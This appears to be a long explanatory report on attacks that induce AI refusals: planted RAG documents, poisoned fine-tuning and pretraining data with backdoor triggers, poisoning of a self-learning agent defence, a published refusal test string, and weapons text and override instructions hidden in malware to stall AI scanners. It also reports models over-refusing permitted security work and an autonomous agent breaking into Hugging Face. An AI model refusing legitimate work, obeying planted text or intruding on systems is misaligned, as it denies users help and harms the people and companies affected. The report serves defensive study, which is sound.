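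To write such a document, the attacker asks one language model for a draft and tests it in a private RAG system that uses a different model. If the draft ranks too low or the second model answers anyway, the first model tries again with that feedback. The attacker never queries the target system. Li and colleagues count about nine model calls per question, compared with 3,913 for a tuned blocker document.

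Adding every document known to contain the answer did little to stop TabooRAG. On Natural Questions, the attack still kept GPT-5.2 from answering 77.8% of questions, while the rate fell to 10.2% for tuned blockers and 0.9% for MutedRAG. TabooRAG must therefore be changing how the model decides whether to answer, not merely crowding out useful documents.

Planted documents tested only against the small Llama-3-8B stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse for similar reasons. As evidence, they found that models from different companies failed on the same questions more often than chance would predict. This fits their hypothesis, but the overlap could also arise because some planted documents are convincing enough to fool many models, even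 if those models' rules on refusing have little in common.

The nine models include no Claude or Gemini model, and nobody seems to have published tests of these attacks on Astra or other leading models from late 2026.

### Defences at the retrieval stage

Rewording the question can weaken a tuned blocker, which depends on the exact wording of its target. When Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rephrase each question, the attack's success rate fell to between 2% and 16%. Without any attack, rewording caused 5% to 14% of questions to lose their answers, although a similar share gained one. MutedRAG's forbidden request works with any wording, and its success rate on HotpotQA rose from 94.7% to 97.1% after rewording. Against TabooRAG, rewording cut the success rate on MS MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8% but made almost no difference on the other two collections.

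**Filtering out unnatural text.** Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of $n$ tokens. If the model gives the $i$-th token a probability of $p_i$ after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1} \cdot \frac{1}{p_2} \cdots \frac{1}{p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

In Shafran and colleagues' test, ordinary documents scored 15.9 on average and tuned blockers scored 290.6, so a filter could catch nearly all the blockers. Suo and colleagues concede that MutedRAG's texts also have difficulty getting past such a filter, because they switch abruptly from a normal question to a forbidden one. TabooRAG's documents read like encyclopedia entries or legal notices, and their scores overlap with those of genuine documents.

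**Removing duplicates.** MutedRAG reuses the same wording around its forbidden requests, so Suo and colleagues tried deleting identical texts. This didn't affect the black-box attack, because each text begins with a different question, so none are identical. They tested a very weak version of the defence, and a filter that looked for repeated passages within documents would have a much better chance of working.

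**Retrieving more documents.** Additional genuine documents partly counteracted tuned blockers. Going from five retrieved documents to ten lowered the blockers' success from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna-7B. The success of MutedRAG and TabooRAG generally rose as the system retrieved more documents. For TabooRAG, this is partly because a longer list is more likely to include the planted document.

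**Training the model to ignore planted instructions.** Shafran and colleagues used just 20 questions to test two methods that teach a model to separate instructions from data. With StruQ, blunt orders to refuse usually succeeded less often, but tuned blockers often worked better than before, and in one case their success rate rose from 60% to 80%. SecAlign also trains the model away from the replies an attacker wants, and tuned blockers succeeded against it only 5% to 20% of the time. SecAlign's developers warn that the model may start to ignore legitimate instructions too.

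Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check whether the retrieved documents supported each refusal, but TabooRAG's success rate barely changed. This is unsurprising, since the planted document supplies the reason for refusing, and the refusal might be correct if the document's claims were true. The checker would need to know whether they were. A fake-news classifier that screened new documents did somewhat better, reducing the attack's success rate from 76.3% to 53.7% on Natural Questions and from 94.5% to 76.9% on HotpotQA, but it made almost no difference on MS MARCO. All these experiments assume that a stranger can add documents to the database, so the attacks would be much harder to carry out if the operator accepted only documents from known sources.

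## Training data that teaches a model to refuse

An attacker who gets examples into a model's training data can train the model to refuse harmless requests wherever people use it, whereas a planted document affects only the systems that retrieve it.

### AutoPoison

The name "over-refusal attack" comes from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023). Instruction tuning is the stage of training in which a model learns to act as an assistant from example requests with good answers. Developers often take these examples from volunteers or public datasets, which gives an attacker a chance to add malicious ones.

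The method, AutoPoison, has a helper model write the refusals:

1. The attacker takes an ordinary instruction from a public dataset.
2. The attacker puts a sentence in front of it: "Tell me why you cannot answer the following question."
3. The helper model, GPT-3.5, makes up a plausible reason for not answering.
4. The attacker deletes the added sentence and pairs the original instruction with the refusal.

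Shu and colleagues replaced the answers in 1% to 10% of a dataset of 52,000 examples. They used the data to train OPT, an open model from Meta, in three sizes (350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters), then tested the models on about 15,000 instructions from a different dataset. A poisoned model declined to name the largest US state on the grounds that it had no access to real-time information, and declined to explain how to fix an air conditioner on the grounds that it had no access to the air conditioner.

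The researchers counted only refusals that gave a reason. They published the counts by model size and share of poisoned training data as a graph, without exact numbers. The mid-sized model learned to refuse fastest. In a parallel attack that made models mention a brand name, larger models were more susceptible, so size doesn't have one consistent effect even within this family of old models. A cruder attack used the same apology every time, with no reason given. The models copied it, so they gave fewer reasoned refusals as the share of poisoned data rose.

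AutoPoison's refusals easily pass a perplexity filter, which deletes unnatural text. Their average perplexity was 3.68, slightly below the 3.90 of the genuine answers, so the filter would tend to delete genuine answers first. The fixed apology scored 8.32. The refusals score low because a language model wrote them, which makes them easy for another language model to predict. They also stay on topic, scoring 0.59 on a measure of how closely a reply matches its instruction in meaning, compared with 0.62 for the genuine answers and 0.04 for the fixed apology.

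Neither check tests whether the reply answers the question. When GPT-4 graded replies on a ten-point scale, AutoPoison's refusals averaged 4.36 and clean answers 8.07. Shu and colleagues argue that the attack still stays hidden because the poisoned examples are mixed with many more clean ones whose grades vary widely. But a developer can grade each example separately, and it would be inexpensive to have a model search 52,000 examples for refusals of harmless requests. A developer who did this would probably detect AutoPoison.

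The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, although this is weak evidence that the attack is stealthy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.36% when poisoned and 25.39% when clean. Each question has four options, so both models did about as well as guessing. On open-ended questions graded by GPT-4, the clean model averaged only 2.03 out of 10, so refusing could not lower its score much.

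### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A model that refuses too much in general will also refuse its developer's testers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refuse only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. If a new model refused 10% of them, its developer would very likely notice before release. On FalseReject, a harder set of the same kind, current models already refuse 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts, so a developer could mistake a moderate rise there for ordinary over-caution.

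A backdoor limits the refusals to inputs that contain a trigger. Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of ordinary harmless prompts and a share $a$ of those with the trigger. If a share $t$ of a benchmark's prompts contain the trigger, the measured refusal rate is

$$(1-t)\,r + t\,a$$

If a benchmark contains no triggers, the measured refusal rate equals the model's normal refusal rate, $r$, however strong the backdoor is. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and the model refuses every such prompt, a normal refusal rate of 2% rises only to about 2.1%.

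Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, trained models to refuse any request that began with a fixed date string. They found that success depended heavily on which ordinary requests the attacker turned into poisoned examples. Their search program trained the model on many sets of poisoned examples, learned to predict which sets would work, and tested the most promising ones. The last two columns give the percentage of triggered requests that the model refused.

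| Model | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Random sets (average) | Set found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 4 | 200 | 4 | 72 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 9 | 900 | 20 | 80 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2 | 200 | 16 | 72 |

Kimi-K2.5 has a trillion parameters, and the attackers had access to it only through a fine-tuning service. Large models therefore aren't safe from this kind of attack, although GPT-4o had mostly resisted the sets of 10 and 20 refusal examples that Zhang, Xiong and Mao gave it.

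The poisoned examples work as a group. On LLaMA-3-8B, one well-chosen set of four made the model refuse 76% of triggered requests, but four copies of the best single example had no effect. A developer who tests a model's vulnerability with randomly chosen poison will therefore underestimate what a careful attacker can do. Choosing the examples carefully takes a lot of computation, though. The first row of the table took 1,500 training runs. The LLaMA models also made 50 or 100 passes through their small datasets, compared with three for AutoPoison, so a handful of examples had an unusually strong influence.

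As with the strings in prompt templates, an attacker who uses a date string as the trigger must get it into other people's requests. If the trigger is a topic, users supply it themselves. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used harmless questions about preventing self-harm, recovering from it, or reducing the risks of drug use as the trigger. They poisoned 2% of a dataset meant to stop models from making false refusals.

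Outside the chosen subjects, the dataset reduced over-refusal as advertised. On the FalseReject benchmark, the score for handling harmless requests rose from 53.0 to 90.3 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 50.2 to 86.6 for Gemma 3 4B. But the two models refused 91.7% and 99.7% of new questions about the chosen subjects, respectively. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would conclude that over-refusal had dropped sharply. People who asked about overdoses or self-harm might complain, but the developer could easily mistake the refusals for ordinary caution about a sensitive subject.

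Two standard filters failed to detect the poisoned examples. One flagged inputs with high perplexity and caught none of the poisoned FalseReject examples, whose perplexity was lower than that of clean ones. The other flagged answers that the partly trained model still predicted poorly, but the poisoned answers were so easy to predict that it ranked them as the least suspicious. Reversing that ranking would have separated them from the clean examples almost perfectly, but an attacker who expected this could vary the wording of the refusals.

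Wu and colleagues trained each configuration only once and didn't test whether developers would adopt such a dataset. They also tried poisoning preference data, which pairs answers labelled as better and worse, to teach a negative stance rather than refusal. This attack worked at most 30% of the time. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answers when comparing two, but often didn't write such answers. Refusal may also be harder to teach through preference data, though nobody seems to have published a test of that in 2026.

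### Gibberish and endless replies

Poisoned training data can also deny service without making a model refuse. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first asked seven models for very long outputs, such as a word repeated 16,000 times. The replies averaged less than 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that models rarely write anything longer than the longest answer in their fine-tuning data.

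Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which paired a request to repeat something with an answer of the maximum length. This cost less than $1 through OpenAI's service. Before fine-tuning, the model produced an average of 489 tokens when asked to repeat something. Afterward, it ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens every time, no matter how many repetitions the request specified. GPT-4o mini did the same. Scores on ordinary requests barely changed.

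GPT-4o was apparently much easier to poison this way than with refusals, probably because the attack only extends something the user has asked for. This also limits the harm, because few users ask a chatbot to repeat a word thousands of times, so the attacker would have to send these requests. The operator can stop the attack by capping the length of replies.

A second version does more damage, but the attacker has to train the model and persuade others to download it. The attacker changes the training objective for poisoned examples, which contain the phrase "in 2025 year". If $p_i(\text{end})$ is the probability that the model ends its reply at position $i$, and $K$ is the number of positions, training minimizes

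$$L = \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(\text{end}) + L_{\text{usual}}$$

The first term pushes the probability of stopping towards zero at every position. The second is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the text fluent, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. With 1% of the examples poisoned, the trigger phrase lengthened LLaMA-2-7B's average reply from 135 tokens to 16,384. Without the trigger, replies kept their normal length and quality.

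Gao and colleagues did the same to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. When the trigger appeared, a coding agent wrote a program that never finished, and an agent that operated a computer issued a command for the machine to sleep for more than a day. These attacks worked at least 90% of the time. A time limit on each command would contain most of the damage, and an operator would soon notice an agent that hangs.

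### How much poison it takes

The examples so far are added during fine-tuning, but most of a model's training data comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict text from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much of that text an attacker needs to control. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

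The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents and on none with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

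The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent secretly use a tool. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Muhamed and colleagues needed fewer than ten to induce refusals. Refusal is probably easier to teach because the model can already refuse and only has to learn when to do it.

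Extra clean data may still help when the attacker has barely enough poisoned examples. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and kept the same poisoned examples, their backdoors stopped working in models trained on the whole dataset at every step. With small batches, the usual method, some runs still reached 71%.

### Whether later training removes it

After pretraining, developers train a model further to turn it into a chatbot, which could erase what it learned from poisoned data. Souly and colleagues didn't test their gibberish backdoor against realistic training of this kind. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

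Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them as chatbots on example answers and preference data. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger still produced gibberish in up to 100% of replies after the chatbot training. Without the trigger, the replies were indistinguishable in fluency from those of clean models.

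The gibberish backdoor clearly survived chatbot training even when Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens, or one million. The 250 documents in the later study contained about 420,000 tokens, so the two attacks were roughly the same size. The later attack may therefore survive chatbot training too, but nobody has shown this for 250 documents in a large model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained on only about 5% as much data as a full run of their chosen model would use.

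Not every backdoor lasted through chatbot training. One that was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety afterward. A refusal backdoor might last better, because safety training contains many refusals and would seldom include the trigger. But chatbot training also rewards helpful answers to harmless questions, which could weaken the backdoor. Neither pretraining study tested refusals, so this is a guess.

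### Getting the data in

To attack pretraining, an attacker can edit web pages that are open to anyone. Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who timed edits just before Wikipedia's regular snapshots could alter at least 6.5% of its English text. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for the model they copied, so the attacker could control up to 0.27% of the total, far more than the gibberish attack needs. Developers filter this data, and random characters are easy to detect, but well-written refusals would be harder to filter out.

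They also suggest that a publisher with motives like those of the website owners described earlier could teach future models to produce gibberish after a certain string, then put that string on its own pages. A system that retrieved those pages could not give a useful answer from them. The publisher would have to wait for someone to train a new model on the poisoned text, and would have little control over whether the text survived filtering.

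Fine-tuning data gives the attacker more influence per example than pretraining data does, but companies often check it by hand. Publishing a dataset that developers want, as Wu and colleagues imagine, seems the most realistic way to attack small developers who can't afford to make their own data.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Some researchers look for backdoors inside the model instead of in its data. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues compared clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They found five features that changed in at least two of three backdoors. They then tried suppressing these features in a model with a refusal backdoor they hadn't used in the search.

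Suppressing one of the five features stopped the triggered refusals completely. Suppressing each of the other four reduced them by between 0% and 68%, so a defender who doesn't already know what the backdoor does would have trouble choosing the right one. Still, it is encouraging that suppressing features found with other backdoors reduced refusals at all.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) tests a defence in which the developer poisons 1% of the training data with their own trigger. If the model represents this trigger and the attacker's similarly, removing one should also remove the other. Attack success fell to nearly zero. For refusal backdoors, however, the measured overlap between the two triggers was sometimes hardly greater than the overlap with a harmless change of wording (0.47 against 0.44 in one case), so the defence may work for some other reason.

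Tests for poisoned models can also overlook induced refusals. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting such models, covers four possible attacker goals, including suppressing refusals and changing sentiment, but not inducing refusals. A detector could do well on it and still miss a backdoor that makes a model unhelpful.

### A defence that learns the wrong lesson

Some new defences keep learning after deployment, which gives attackers another chance to teach refusals. Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked one such defence, SED, in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. After each task, a model reviews what the agent did. If the agent did something harmful, another model writes a rule against it, and SED stores the rule for later tasks. The agent's parameters don't change.

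In a simulated Slack workspace, Noor and Jiang hid an instruction telling the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly identified this as an attack. But the rule SED wrote was often too broad and discouraged adding people to channels even when the user asked. Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After a single poisoned episode it completed 18 of 50 (36%), and in a second batch of runs it completed 52%. The agent still did unrelated tasks as well as before, and it resisted all 60 attempts to repeat the original injection.

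SpamBayes failed in much the same way when it learned from correctly labelled spam that ordinary words were suspicious. Checking the labels wouldn't have helped in either case. Further normal use of the agent raised its success rate to roughly 60–65%, but the bad rule stayed in memory.

The attack can begin only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b obeyed it, while GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted. Noor and Jiang tested only one defence and five kinds of legitimate request, so other self-learning defences may behave differently.

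The researchers tried two fixes. The first showed the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack, which raised Nemotron's success rate from 52% to 82%. The second tested each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests and narrowed any rule that blocked them, which raised the rate to 88%. On gpt-oss-120b, the first fix worked better, with a success rate of 72% compared with 60% for the second. Some refusals remained even when the rule was correct, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

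SED could also poison itself without an attacker. Its reviewing model sometimes labelled legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and such a mistake can produce a restrictive rule just as an attack can. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens.

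## Refusal triggers hidden in web pages and malware

People outside research labs also planted refusal triggers in 2026. Website owners and at least one Wikipedia editor used a test string that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had published for programmers. Whoever made the Hades malware put text about nuclear and biological weapons in its files, apparently so that AI scanners would refuse to analyse the files.

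### A test string for programmers

Many programs display Claude's answer as the model writes it. A guardrail checks the conversation at the same time and can cut the answer off partway through. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, when this happens to a Claude 4 or later model, the program receives the code "refusal" as the reason for the stop, but no message to show the user, so the programmer has to write one.

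Anthropic published a fixed string that always triggered a refusal, so that programmers could check that their software handled refusals. Without it, they would have had to write a request dangerous enough to set off a guardrail.

The guardrail reacted to the string anywhere in the model's input, including in text from strangers. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where an attacker could put it, such as web forms, error logs, shared chats and documents that a system retrieves. In a retrieved document, the string would have had the same effect as the blocker documents from the laboratory, without the attacker having to tune thousands of versions.

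### Why one copy could block a whole conversation

A chat model doesn't retain earlier turns, so the program sends it the whole conversation again with each new message. If the string arrives in the third turn, it is also in the input for every later turn. It then triggers a refusal from the guardrail each time, even if the user has moved on to a harmless, unrelated question.

Anthropic tells programmers to delete or change the refused turn before continuing. If a program doesn't, the block lasts until someone clears the history. Frichette points out that an attacker could use this to halt any process that depends on Claude's output, such as code review. A customer could also plant the string in their own sessions to keep an automated compliance check from examining them.

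The second use is harder to notice. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated audit in which Claude reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document's footer contains the string, Claude stops before any check starts. The record can look like that of a normal, completed audit unless the software treats the stop as an error.

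### Keeping Claude away from a website

Aphyr, a blogger who was receiving a lot of AI-written spam, added the string to every page of the blog. Aphyr then asked Claude about one of the pages and got a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had paused the chat.

In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside the tag that marks text as computer code, and had no effect in a page's headers or in an ordinary paragraph. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again, so Aphyr expected a newly added string to take a few days to work.

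The string had no effect on other companies' models, or on software that copies pages without showing them to Claude. It could also interrupt the chats of people who had nothing to do with the spam, such as a reader who asked Claude to summarize a post. One commenter complained that publicizing the trick would lead someone to write a tool that removed the string.

### The Wikipedia talk page

In March 2026, the string stopped an AI agent that was editing Wikipedia. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the incident most fully. An account called TomWikiAssist had begun editing and creating articles on AI safety and forecasting. On March 6, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated, and the account disclosed that it was an agent running on Claude. An editor posted the string on the account's talk page, where editors leave messages for a user. The agent stopped posting, and another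 editor blocked the account.

Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages. When the blocking editor asked about the agent's purpose a few days later, the agent replied at length. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent posted a complaint about the attempt and lost access to the talk page as well. An editor who checked the public history of the agent's code found that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

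*The Refusal String Attack*, a post by clawtom on the agent's blog, describes what the change did. An AI wrote the post, so its details deserve some caution, but they fit what the editor found. The agent fetched the talk page on a schedule, and each time its session ended without an error message. The logs showed only violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested the agent had done something wrong. Removing Wikipedia from its task list didn't help, because earlier runs had left the string in its saved context. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the context and added code that replaced the string with a harmless placeholder before it reached the model.

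Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) adds that the agent also posted ways around the string on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The editors had good reason to stop this agent, which lacked the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. But anyone with a Wikipedia account could have used the same method against an approved agent.

### The fix of May 2026

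Frichette's page now carries a warning that, as of May 2026, Anthropic has patched the behaviour and the string no longer works. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced the change.

The patch removed one trigger but didn't change how refusals persist. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a newer version of the documentation with an example for Claude Opus 5.5, still warns that refusals will continue if the program doesn't reset the conversation. Any other text that sets off the guardrail can therefore block a conversation in the same way.

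### Weapons text in the Hades malware

Hades spread through PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install Python packages. The security firm Socket found 37 malicious files there in early June 2026 and later identified 23 more malicious package versions. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes this second group, which included tampered versions of six real bioinformatics packages and fakes named with misspellings of popular packages. The malware steals passwords and access keys from programmers' computers, and the attackers can use a stolen publishing key to release more infected packages.

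The main file begins with a long comment, which is text that the computer skips when it runs the code. It contains fake system instructions and, according to SC Media's report on Socket's findings, requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. The malicious code follows the comment. Socket thinks the attackers were targeting tools that pass the beginning of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted. Such a tool might refuse or get confused before it reached the malicious code.

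Reports differ on what the comment contains. StepSecurity describes instructions for an AI tool to ignore the code below and report the package as clean, and doesn't mention weapons. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* repeats that description. But OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also reports text about weapons, in a file from the package gpsea. StepSecurity lists gpsea among the packages with an identical payload. The comment may contain both kinds of text, or the attackers may have used more than one version, since Zscaler lists two variants of the file.

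It is also unclear who wrote it. OSV attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, but Zscaler notes that the group published the source code of its earlier malware on May 12, so anyone could have adapted it by June.

### Whether the text stopped any scanner

Nobody seems to have shown that the weapons text made a working security scanner miss Hades. Socket says only that such text can cause refusals in weak systems. OSV says the text makes scanners skip the file, but reports no test of this.

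The one reported case of a model stopping comes from Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. A user on X asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to scan the file and got the "Chat paused" notice. Tom's Hardware calls this test unscientific, and it did not include a scan of the same file without the comment. The malware itself could have caused the stop, because Fable's guardrails check every request for several kinds of danger, which Anthropic says include malware and attack tools.

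Still, the comment is a plausible cause. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* describes filters that scan both inputs and outputs for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that sometimes flag normal messages. Fable 5 was even stricter on biology at first, because Anthropic deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

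Socket's AI scanner caught one of the new packages, langchain-core-mcp. After *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the Socket report, a reader asked whether this meant the scanner had handled the weapons text. The detection doesn't show this, because the package didn't include the file with the comment, only a loader that searched the computer for that file.

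Some evidence from before Hades suggests that weapons text alone may not be enough to trigger a refusal. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, planted various kinds of text in a harmless program and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse it. Fake system prompts about weapons didn't cause a refusal when the code was readable. The model recognized such text as unused code or prompt injection. Guzmán Lorenzo ran each version only once.

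Working code that looked like malware had a much stronger effect. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused all three times when the program contained readable functions for tasks such as writing ransom notes. When Guzmán Lorenzo scrambled the same functions in another single run, however, Opus 4.6 treated the job as a forensic investigation and decoded them.

The wording of the request also mattered. Opus 4.6 refused in none of five runs when asked to unscramble a program that contained misleading names but no malware, but in five out of five when the prompt presented the job as a security task. This is worrying for scanners, which always ask about security. But Guzmán Lorenzo counted refusals by searching for words such as "malware" and "compromised", which could easily appear in a helpful security review. A hand check of ten replies, including some to security prompts, found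 no mistakes in the count.

These results don't contradict the trial with Fable, which is a newer model with different guardrails. The closest demonstration of the method on a leading model is still the fingerprinting script that Astra refused to untangle in October 2026, and that script wasn't malware.

Socket stresses that conventional detection still works on Hades. A scanner can search for known patterns, parse the structure of the code, or run the package in a closed environment and watch what it does. None of these methods uses a model that might refuse to read about weapons. Running the package can fail, though, because Hades contains code to detect closed environments and, according to Tom's Hardware, may wipe itself when it finds one.

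### The Skynet sample of 2025

An earlier attempt to mislead AI scanners relied on them obeying instructions in the file they were checking. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the program that told any AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that there was no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ignored this text and continued their analysis.

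The sample looked like an unfinished experiment. It displayed on screen the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Dark Reading's *And Now Malware That Tells AI to Ignore It?* (2025) calls the sample the first known malware of its kind and quotes Eli Smadja of Check Point, who expected attackers' methods to improve.

The weapons text in Hades is a refusal trigger and doesn't need the model to obey it, so resistance to embedded instructions, which defeated Skynet, doesn't by itself protect against it. The newer method therefore looks more promising for attackers, but Check Point's Skynet tests used a known sample and two named models, and there are no comparable results for Hades.

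### Removing a string and removing a subject

A fixed string is easy to deal with. The Wikipedia agent's operator needed only a search-and-replace step, and Anthropic could disable the string for everyone at once. Disabling it made no one less safe, because the string was unrelated to any real danger.

Weapons text is much harder to remove. An attacker can word it in countless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases would never be complete. Anthropic also cannot make its guardrails ignore weapons text inside files, because a user who wanted help with a weapon could then put the request in a file. Anthropic gave a related reason for Fable 5's strict guardrails at launch, saying that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The company says it has since been working to reduce false positives.

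Despite this advantage, alarming keywords are less reliable than the test string. Olejnik notes that the string worked every time, whereas the keywords cause a refusal only under some policies and in some contexts.

For Hades, a scanner could delete all comments before showing the code to a model. This loses little, since the computer ignores comments. But a commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that attackers can also put such text in variable names, which the model reads and the computer treats as labels. Similarly, the fingerprinting script has functions named after lethal doses of poison. A scanner could replace every name with a neutral one, but this would also remove names that help explain what the code does.

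### Keeping untrusted text apart

Zscaler recommends putting the scanner's instructions in the system prompt and the package's file in a separate, clearly marked place as material to examine. Like Fetterman's advice to treat text in a file as evidence, this helps more against planted instructions than against text meant to trigger a refusal.

Isolation can also limit how much work a refusal disrupts. The Wikipedia agent's blog suggests fetching web pages in a separate process, so that a failure there doesn't end the agent's main session. Olejnik advises keeping each item's state separate, so that one refusal can't stop a whole batch. A scanner could go further and send each part of a file to the model in a fresh conversation. If the model refused over the opening comment, the scanner could still have it analyze the rest of the file.

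### Treating a refusal as a warning sign

When a check doesn't finish, a scanner that lets the file through fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed. If a scanner fails open, a refusal is as useful to the malware's author as a false "clean" verdict. Zscaler therefore advises escalating any file a scanner refuses to analyse and never clearing it. Olejnik similarly recommends marking the result as "assessment incomplete" and sending the file to a tool that doesn't use a language model.

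The software first has to detect the refusal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons* explains that the final result now includes the reason for the stop, so programmers who build agents on Claude no longer have to search for it in the stream of partial output. But the company's 2025 documentation lists three forms of refusal, and only one uses the "refusal" code. Some rejected inputs produce an ordinary error, and when the model itself declines, it does so in normal text. The safest design is probably to require an explicit verdict of "clean" or "malicious" and treat any other result as unfinished.

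Anthropic's newer documentation also suggests retrying a refused request on another model. On the Fable models, many blocked requests can go to a less capable Claude model, with a visible notice. That is better than no answer, but the attacker has still forced the defender to use a weaker model.

A refusal can also be evidence that a package is malicious. Suppose a scanner checks a million packages, of which 1,000 are malicious. If 100 of the malicious ones contain text that makes the scanner refuse, and the scanner also refuses one harmless package in 10,000, it will refuse about 200 packages. About half of those will be malicious, compared with one in 1,000 of all packages.

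A refusal is weaker evidence of malware in software where dangerous subjects are normal. If the scanner refused one harmless bioinformatics package in 100, only about 1% of the refused packages would be malicious, assuming the other proportions stayed the same. That is still ten times the usual rate, but it would produce too many false alarms to send every refused package straight to a human analyst. An attacker could create even more by putting alarming text in large numbers of harmless packages. A conventional scanner should therefore examine the refused files before analysts do. The analysts who get the remaining files may also need a model that will help them, which security teams couldn't count on in the Hugging Face incident.

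## Security teams refused help during a cyberattack

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. When the security team asked leading AI models to help work out what the intruder had done, guardrails blocked the requests. There is no evidence that anyone planned the refusals. The ordinary traces of a break-in were enough to cause them.

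### The break-in and the blocked analysis

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. This let the agent run its own code on one of the company's machines. The agent then collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal computing clusters over a weekend.

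Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical write-up dated July 27, describes how the agent got in and how the team investigated. In an accompanying replay, Hugging Face counts 17,613 logged actions between July 9 and July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these happened on July 11, when the agent was spreading through the network.

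The team wanted AI agents to read the whole log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading commercial models hosted on their developers' servers. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the intruder used to control its programs. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

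The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure doesn't give the number of blocked requests or the time lost to them, so the incident shows that such refusals happen but not how common or harmful they are.

### The attacker was a model under test

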